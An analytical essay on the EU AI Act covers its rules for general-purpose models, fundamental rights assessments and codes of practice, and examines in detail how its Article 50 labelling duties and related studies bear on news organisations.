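The definition is the clearest success. It is based on what a model can do and, as the law firm Taylor Wessing notes, applies however the provider places the model on the market. The Act is less successful on technological neutrality, since the threshold for systemic risk counts the computation used in training. CERRE (2025), a Brussels think tank, warns that parts of the Act risk locking in particular technologies and business arrangements. The organisers also did not get the legal certainty they wanted. João Quintais, who took part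 in the workshop, and Michael Veale found many unclear points and contradictions in the rules for models (Veale and Quintais (2026), *The Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*).

Article 27 of the EU AI Act requires some deployers to assess how certain high-risk systems could affect fundamental rights before first using them. The requirement applies to public bodies, private companies that provide public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. It does not apply to the systems' providers. Deployers must describe who could be harmed and how, how people will oversee the system, and what will happen if something goes wrong. A ministry that screens job applicants with AI must make this assessment, but a supermarket chain using the same software need not.

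The nearest equivalent for developers is the top tier's risk assessment under Article 55, which the Act does not require them to publish. Article 53 generally requires developers to record a model's energy consumption, but this is far less than the environmental assessment the organisers wanted. The organisers had also complained that Parliament's requirement for a "sufficiently detailed summary" of training data was vague. The Act keeps that phrase, with a template from the AI Office to clarify it.

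The law firm Steptoe explains that Article 85 allows any person or organisation with grounds to suspect a breach to complain to a market surveillance authority, the national body that checks products. AlgorithmWatch could therefore file a complaint. The authority has to take complaints into account, but the article gives the complainant no remedy against the company. However, the legislators added the Act to the EU directive on representative actions, which lets consumer organisations go to court on behalf of many people.

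The right to an explanation is also narrow. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, it covers decisions that a deployer bases on most kinds of AI system listed in Annex III, if they have legal or similarly significant effects and the person affected believes they harm their health, safety or fundamental rights. If a bank refuses someone a loan because of an AI credit score, that person can ask the bank what part the system played and what the main elements of the decision were. The article gives them no right to an explanation from the model's developer. Nor does it cover a voter whom a chatbot misinforms about a candidate, because no deployer has made such a decision about the voter.

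### Codes of practice

Negotiators added codes of practice for general-purpose models to the Act during the trilogue, which gave the three governments part of what they wanted. Under Article 56, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 56 Codes of practice* (2024), the AI Office must encourage and facilitate such codes and aim to have them cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The office "may invite" providers to sign, in the version published by the Future of Life Institute, but cannot force them. A provider that doesn't sign must still meet the duties and show how it does so.

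The governments had wanted mandatory self-regulation instead of detailed legal duties for models, with no sanctions at first. The adopted Act made the duties law and left only the code voluntary. It did delay sanctions, as the governments had wished, and the Commission could not fine model providers during the first year of the duties. But the legislators fixed the date when fines would begin in advance, rather than making it depend on evidence of repeated breaches.

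Companies can still pressure the code's drafters by threatening not to sign it. The industry association CCIA (2024) argued that the code had to be attractive to providers, who might otherwise rely on their own compliance programmes. Google signed the finished code in 2025, while Meta refused. Kutterer and Karathanasis (2025), in *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, describe conflicting interests and growing political pressure during the drafting.

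Civil society had some access through groups such as ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, which sent an expert to the working groups. ALLAI urged the drafters to cover health, safety and fundamental rights in the section on safety and security, because emerging practice in that field often omits them or treats them as merely technical. The workshop's organisers had feared something similar from technical standards. ALLAI could argue its case, but it could not put pressure on the drafters by refusing to sign, as a model developer could.

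### Resemblance and influence

The organisers often asked negotiators to keep or extend articles that Parliament had already adopted, so the brief cannot be credited with everything in the Act that resembles it. Parliament's June text would have required developers of foundation models to identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights before release, as the Berkman Klein Center (2023) notes. Deployers' impact assessments also came from Parliament.

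Other groups made similar demands, some of them earlier. Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), published more than a year before the workshop, includes a warning from ALLAI that leaving general-purpose systems out of the Act would shift the whole burden of compliance to their users. In April 2023, experts convened by the AI Now Institute, with more than 50 signatories, asked legislators to regulate development as well as use and to stop developers from escaping responsibility through a standard disclaimer. Unlike the Amsterdam group, they thought the Council's definition of general-purpose AI was a good model.

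BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, also claims credit for the right to an explanation, writing that it successfully called for Article 86. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, describes the right as having entered the Act "relatively quietly". The workshop may have helped to get the right included, but many others may have too.

The organisers' additions to Parliament's position are a fairer test of the brief's influence. They wanted fundamental rights assessments by providers, data access for researchers and a reversed burden of proof, and the negotiators adopted none of these. The definition is an exception, but the negotiators did not need the brief to arrive at it, because Parliament's definition of a foundation model already relied on generality. The Act separates models from systems, as did the joint paper by Italy,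 France and Germany, whereas the brief used "GPAI" for both, but this does not prove that the three governments caused the separation.

### The 2025 survey on easing the rules

By 2025 the Commission was talking about simplifying the Act. Helberger, Morosoli and colleagues surveyed public opinion on AI regulation in *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025). That April, 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States answered an online questionnaire. The samples were nationally representative of people aged 18 to 70 by age, gender, education and region.

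Respondents chose the three aspects of life they thought AI regulation should protect most. Human rights came first in every country. Economic well-being came next in four countries, and national security in Denmark and the Netherlands. Respondents also rated their agreement with six statements about regulation. Overall, they did not want companies to develop AI without government restrictions, and they wanted governments to decide when AI is safe. They strongly supported a right to complain and thought developers should involve citizens in design.

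The researchers conclude that citizens do not favour deregulation. In the University of Amsterdam's *There is a mismatch between what governments decide on AI regulation* (2025), Morosoli also calls the argument that regulation hampers innovation "misleading" and proposes citizen assemblies and reserved seats on advisory bodies. The survey supports the general conclusion that people want governments to have a role, but it cannot show whether regulation slows innovation.

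Respondents also wanted governments to regulate only high-risk AI systems, which is closer to the position of Google and the three governments in 2023 than to the duties for all general-purpose AI in the lab's brief. Their high ranking of economic well-being could support either stricter or lighter rules, because governments argue that lighter rules bring investment and jobs. The survey did not make respondents choose between stricter rules and cheaper or earlier products, and the researchers acknowledge that many were ambivalent about how to regulate.

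Only two of the six countries are in the EU. The survey also took place seven months before the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, so respondents were not judging the EU's later decision to delay the high-risk rules.

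## What the Act asks of news organisations

The distrust of technical standards in the 2023 brief also appears in Natali Helberger's *FutureNewsCorp, or how the AI Act changed the future of news* (2024), a story set in 2043 about Europe's largest news company. Helberger published it in a law journal as a "legal fiction scenario", a story that explores the possible consequences of a draft law. In the story, the power to decide what counts as responsible AI passes from regulators and editors to technology developers and standards bodies, and this changes how the whole news industry works.

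*Relevance of the AI Act and the Council of Europe Convention* (Helberger, 2024), an expert opinion for Switzerland's Federal Media Commission, explains how this could happen. The Act requires providers of high-risk systems to protect fundamental rights, but does not define when a system puts those rights at risk. The provider therefore makes the first judgement, which courts and specialised agencies have usually made. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, a technical specification from one of the European standards bodies, is presumed to comply, and its customer mainly has to follow the instructions.

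Suppose software that chooses which articles each reader sees were classed as high-risk. A standard might test whether it works equally well for men and women, while an editor might care more about whether readers still come across views they dislike. If the standard has no test for that, the software would still be presumed lawful by the time it reached the newsroom.

A scenario can show that each step is legally possible and that nobody has to consult an editor, but not how likely the outcome is, because its author also decides how publishers, regulators and courts react. In a different scenario, publishers might join the standards committees, or a court might reject a weak standard. The adopted Act also leaves most news software outside the high-risk rules, so the standards for those rules will not apply to it. Developers now influence newsrooms mainly through general-purpose models and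 the contracts that come with them.

### Developers, service builders and customers

The only high-risk use in Annex III that concerns the media is influencing elections, and Helberger considers that entry vague enough to cover data journalism about an election or software that recommends political news. Otherwise, a newsroom can use AI to transcribe interviews, choose headlines or write whole articles with few duties under the Act. National governments have little room to add stricter rules because the Act sets a maximum level of regulation as well as a minimum.

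Whatever the risk level of an AI system, its providers and deployers must take steps so that their staff know enough about AI for the work they do with it. In Helberger's view, this includes knowledge of legal and ethical questions. In a survey by the University of Amsterdam and the Associated Press, one in five respondents said they needed training to use generative AI more responsibly. One respondent objected that "time spent on training is time not spent on journalism", and that a small organisation could not afford it.

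A news organisation's other duties depend on its role. A few train their own general-purpose models, as Bloomberg has done. These publishers have the same duties as any other model provider, and they have to test a model for harm only if it reaches the systemic-risk tier.

A publisher that builds a service on somebody else's model, such as a chatbot that answers questions from the newspaper's archive, is the provider of an AI system. It must ensure that readers know they are talking to a machine, and it can ask the model's developer for documentation of what the model can and cannot do. Helberger warns that the value of this right depends on how detailed the documentation is and whether the publisher employs anyone who can assess it.

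The Act gives the least help to publishers that buy finished tools. Except for the largest models, compliance with the Act does not show that the developer tested for harm to the media or the public. Developers also write the contracts. Some reserve the right to change or end the service without warning, and some forbid customers to scrape or reverse-engineer their models, which hampers reporters investigating those models.

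Legislators kept the rules for most models light partly to help European developers. According to Helberger, this may have the perverse effect of leading cautious publishers to prefer the largest models, because the law requires developers to test those. The advantage is probably small, since the tests concern large-scale dangers and a regional newspaper learns little from them about whether a model gets the names of local councillors right.

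### Labels for AI-written text

Article 50(4) applies most directly to journalism. A deployer that publishes AI-generated or AI-manipulated text to inform the public on matters of public interest must disclose that AI generated or manipulated it. This duty does not apply if the text has undergone human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it.

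In guidelines approved on 20 July, the European Commission (2026) interprets "public interest" broadly, to cover politics, public health, consumer safety, and any scientific or cultural development that may be a subject of public debate. Text behind a paywall counts as published, but a news summary that a chatbot shows to a single user does not. Human review means that someone with relevant knowledge has examined the substance of the text and at least checked the facts. A spelling check or a check by a second AI system is not enough. Readers should also be able to find out easily who holds editorial responsibility.

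For example, a newspaper might use a language model to write a short website summary of a reporter's article about a town council's decision to close a swimming pool. An editor compares the summary with the article, corrects a claim that the 14 to 11 vote was unanimous, and approves it. The publisher is legally responsible for the site and gives its contact details there. The summary needs no label, even though the model wrote most of it.

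If the website posts such summaries automatically, each one needs a visible label because nobody has read it, even if a human wrote the article and an editor checked it. A summary also needs a label if an editor approves it and an AI system then rewrites it for the mobile app, because a substantive change after approval cancels the exemption. A publisher that omits the label faces the same maximum fine as the provider of a general-purpose model, except that for small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the fixed sum and the share of turnover.

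Helberger called the rule's practical relevance for the media "minimal, symbolic at best". Informing the public is the main task of editorial media, and the exemption releases them from the duty. The Commission's guidelines, which came almost two years later, make the exemption harder to claim than this suggests. An editorial policy is not enough, because somebody has to check each text. The rule changes nothing for a newspaper that already checks everything it prints, but a site that produces hundreds of AI articles a day must either label them or pay people to read them.

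The exemption covers only text. Deepfakes need a label even if an editor has approved them. These are AI-made images, recordings or videos that resemble real people, places or events and could pass as authentic. One of the Commission's examples is a newspaper podcast that clones its presenters' voices. News reporting cannot use the less intrusive label allowed for obvious satire and fiction.

There is a good case for the exemption. Agnes Stenbom gave the industry's view at a panel described in AlgoSoc's *The EU AI Act and its Implications for the Media Sector* (2024), and worried that detailed rules on what publishers tell their readers might come too close to regulating journalism. Helberger lists the media's long history of self-regulation among the arguments against special AI rules for the sector. An editor who takes responsibility for a text also gives readers someone to complain to,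 which a label does not. Helberger also points out that readers who know a machine wrote something still don't know whether it is true.

But the exemption also creates a problem for press freedom. Nobody can tell from a published article whether an editor checked it, so an authority that doubts a newspaper's claim has to ask how the newsroom works. A duty to label all AI text would avoid questions about editing, though the authority would still have to find out whether the newsroom had used AI.

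### What readers want to know

Piasecki, Morosoli and colleagues (2024), in *AI-generated journalism*, tested how readers respond to labels. They showed each of 227 Dutch people either a neutral headline about a private donation to the national museum or a politicised one about rising immigration, with a label attributing the article to either a human journalist or AI. Participants then rated, on scales from 1 to 7, what they would do with the article, whether they would feel manipulated and what control they wanted over their news.

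The label made no significant difference to whether people would share the article, pay for it or report it as misleading. Only the topic mattered, with people more inclined to talk to friends about immigration than about the museum. But 60.3 percent agreed that they would feel manipulated if the news they read had been written by AI instead of a human journalist and nobody had told them, while 21.5 percent disagreed.

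The researchers conclude that the exemption for reviewed text is against the audience's interests. They propose exempting a newsroom only if a journalist has transformed the text so much that it no longer counts as AI-generated. The Commission's guidelines require much less, since an editor who checks the substance does not have to rewrite anything.

The survey does not support the researchers' conclusion about the exemption. The question compared AI with a human journalist and did not mention an editor checking the AI's text, so the result does not show how many of the 60.3 percent would feel just as manipulated by a checked article. Helberger also overstated the result when she wrote in the Swiss opinion that people would "always" feel manipulated.

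The experiment was too small to show that labels have no effect. In the researchers' statistical test, an analysis of variance, the residual degrees of freedom equal the number of people analysed minus the number of groups. They report 203, which with four groups implies 207 people, 20 fewer than took part. That is about 52 per group. By a common rule of thumb, a comparison of two groups of that size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least

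2.8 × √(2/52) ≈ 0.55

standard deviations. For sharing an article online, this is almost a full point on the seven-point scale. The average answer to that question was 2.08, so most people did not want to share the article anyway and an AI label had little room to put them off.

An appendix shows that the label did affect trust in one case, the immigration headline. People trusted that headline and its source less when the label named AI than when it named a human journalist. The researchers therefore go too far in reassuring publishers that labels seem to have no direct effect on trustworthiness.

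The researchers also describe 3 as the midpoint of their scale, but the midpoint of a scale from 1 to 7 is 4. They therefore report "moderately high agreement" with wanting to filter out news from a particular source, when the average of 3.85 is slightly on the side of disagreement. The averages for all seven kinds of control in the survey are on that side. A sizeable minority did want more control, including the 38.1 percent who wanted to be able to complain to the news organisation. But the researchers' claim that readers want a choice as well as transparency does not hold for the average participant.

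Piasecki and colleagues acknowledge a different result from Altay and Gilardi (2023), who found that people were less willing to share headlines with an AI label because they thought them less accurate. According to the study's title, this applied even to true or human-made headlines, because readers assumed that AI had done everything. If so, a label on a carefully edited article could mislead readers about how it was made. *Media groups agree on joint guidelines for AI transparency* (Van der Ceelen, 2026) describes the same difficulty at the Dutch news site IO+, where naming an AI writer may give the impression that no human was involved.

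The lab's newer evidence comes from surveys rather than experiments. Helberger and colleagues report that 1,545 Dutch people rated human-written articles as the most credible and AI-written ones as the least, with articles written by both in between. Readers apparently care whether a human took part, a detail missing from the 2024 question. Dutch focus group participants also expected news organisations to be open about AI at all times, so better evidence might still favour the lab's position. A new experiment could test this by telling some readers that an editor had checked the AI's text.

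### Article 50 since August 2026

Publishers had little time to prepare, because the Commission approved its guidelines only 13 days before Article 50 began to apply on 2 August. In a covering communication, the European Commission (2026) explained that the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once all the language versions were ready. The web page for the *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (European Commission, 2026), last updated on 5 November, now offers the translations.

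There is also a voluntary code of practice on marking and labelling AI content. Independent experts drew it up, and the Commission published it on 10 June (Munch, 2026, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*). Authorities will mainly check whether signatories keep to the code. Under the guidelines, companies that have not signed should explain how they comply, for instance by comparing their own measures with those in the code. The code is thus a benchmark even for these companies, much as Helberger feared technical standards would be. News publishers have more freedom than most companies, because the Commission lets them rely on their existing editorial processes to claim the exemption for text.

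In September the lab's partners NPO and DPG Media published guidelines with two other Dutch and Belgian media companies, Mediahuis and Talpa. According to van der Ceelen, the guidelines help producers recognise a deepfake and choose the right logo or audio message. Technical improvements that leave the content, meaning and context unchanged generally need no label. The guidelines cover images, audio and video, but not text. Piasecki and colleagues had urged publishers to tell readers about AI-written text even where the law does not require it, and each company can still decide whether to do so.

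AI developers have a separate duty to mark what their systems generate in machine-readable form. Kovalchuk (2026), in *Can the EU AI Act's Transparency Rules Strengthen Democratic Resilience?*, reports that Anthropic now puts an invisible watermark in text from Claude models released after 2 August. An article checked by an editor may therefore carry a hidden watermark but no visible label. A screenshot or a change of file format can be enough to lose track of where content came from, and propagandists can use models that add no watermark. Helberger warned in 2024 that people with bad intentions would have no reason to obey the labelling rules unless others could detect AI content reliably.

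It is too early to say whether the rule has changed what newsrooms do. The Media and Journalism Research Center's *AI Transparency in European News Media* (2026) describes a study of how European news organisations interpret the rule and what they tell their audiences. The study was under way in August.

### Control of the infrastructure

A newspaper can follow all these rules and still depend on a technology company it cannot influence. This is why Helberger and colleagues, in their June 2026 study for the Council of Europe, do not think safe technology is enough. They believe most people overlook this dependence. Their Dutch respondents' greatest fears included someone using AI to make them think they were talking to a human, and labels can help with that.

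For journalism, the researchers are most concerned about chatbots and AI search tools that use news articles to answer questions, so readers no longer need to visit the newspaper's site. In a comparison they cite, all eight tools tested frequently failed to identify the right article, publisher or link. Paid licensing deals did not guarantee publishers correct citations. In a study by 22 public broadcasters, 45 percent of AI answers had at least one significant problem, such as an invented fact or a faulty source.

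Publishers that license their articles to AI companies receive money and visibility, but they help improve products that may one day replace them. Smaller outlets and independent journalists are unlikely to get the same terms as large publishers, so the researchers expect inequality within the industry to grow. However, they call the effect on media diversity theoretical for now.

The error rates show that AI assistants handle news badly, but not that concentrated ownership is the cause. Many competing developers could produce equally unreliable assistants. The argument about concentration is stronger for bargaining, because a newspaper that objects to one developer's terms needs other developers to negotiate with.

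Helberger and colleagues want the Council of Europe to define "public interest innovation" and to advise on how the choice of which technology to buy affects democracy. They favour open datasets, decentralisation and systems that work together over scale, and they want public-interest information infrastructures. However, public infrastructure could give a government hostile to the press some influence over the tools journalists use.

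The Council of Europe's convention on AI could support part of this programme. As Helberger explained in the Swiss opinion, it requires states to protect fair access to public debate and people's ability to form opinions freely. It also forbids the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions and, read broadly, this might cover the media's dependence on large technology companies. But the convention's wording is vague, and Helberger expects much to depend on whether individual governments are willing to interpret it that way.
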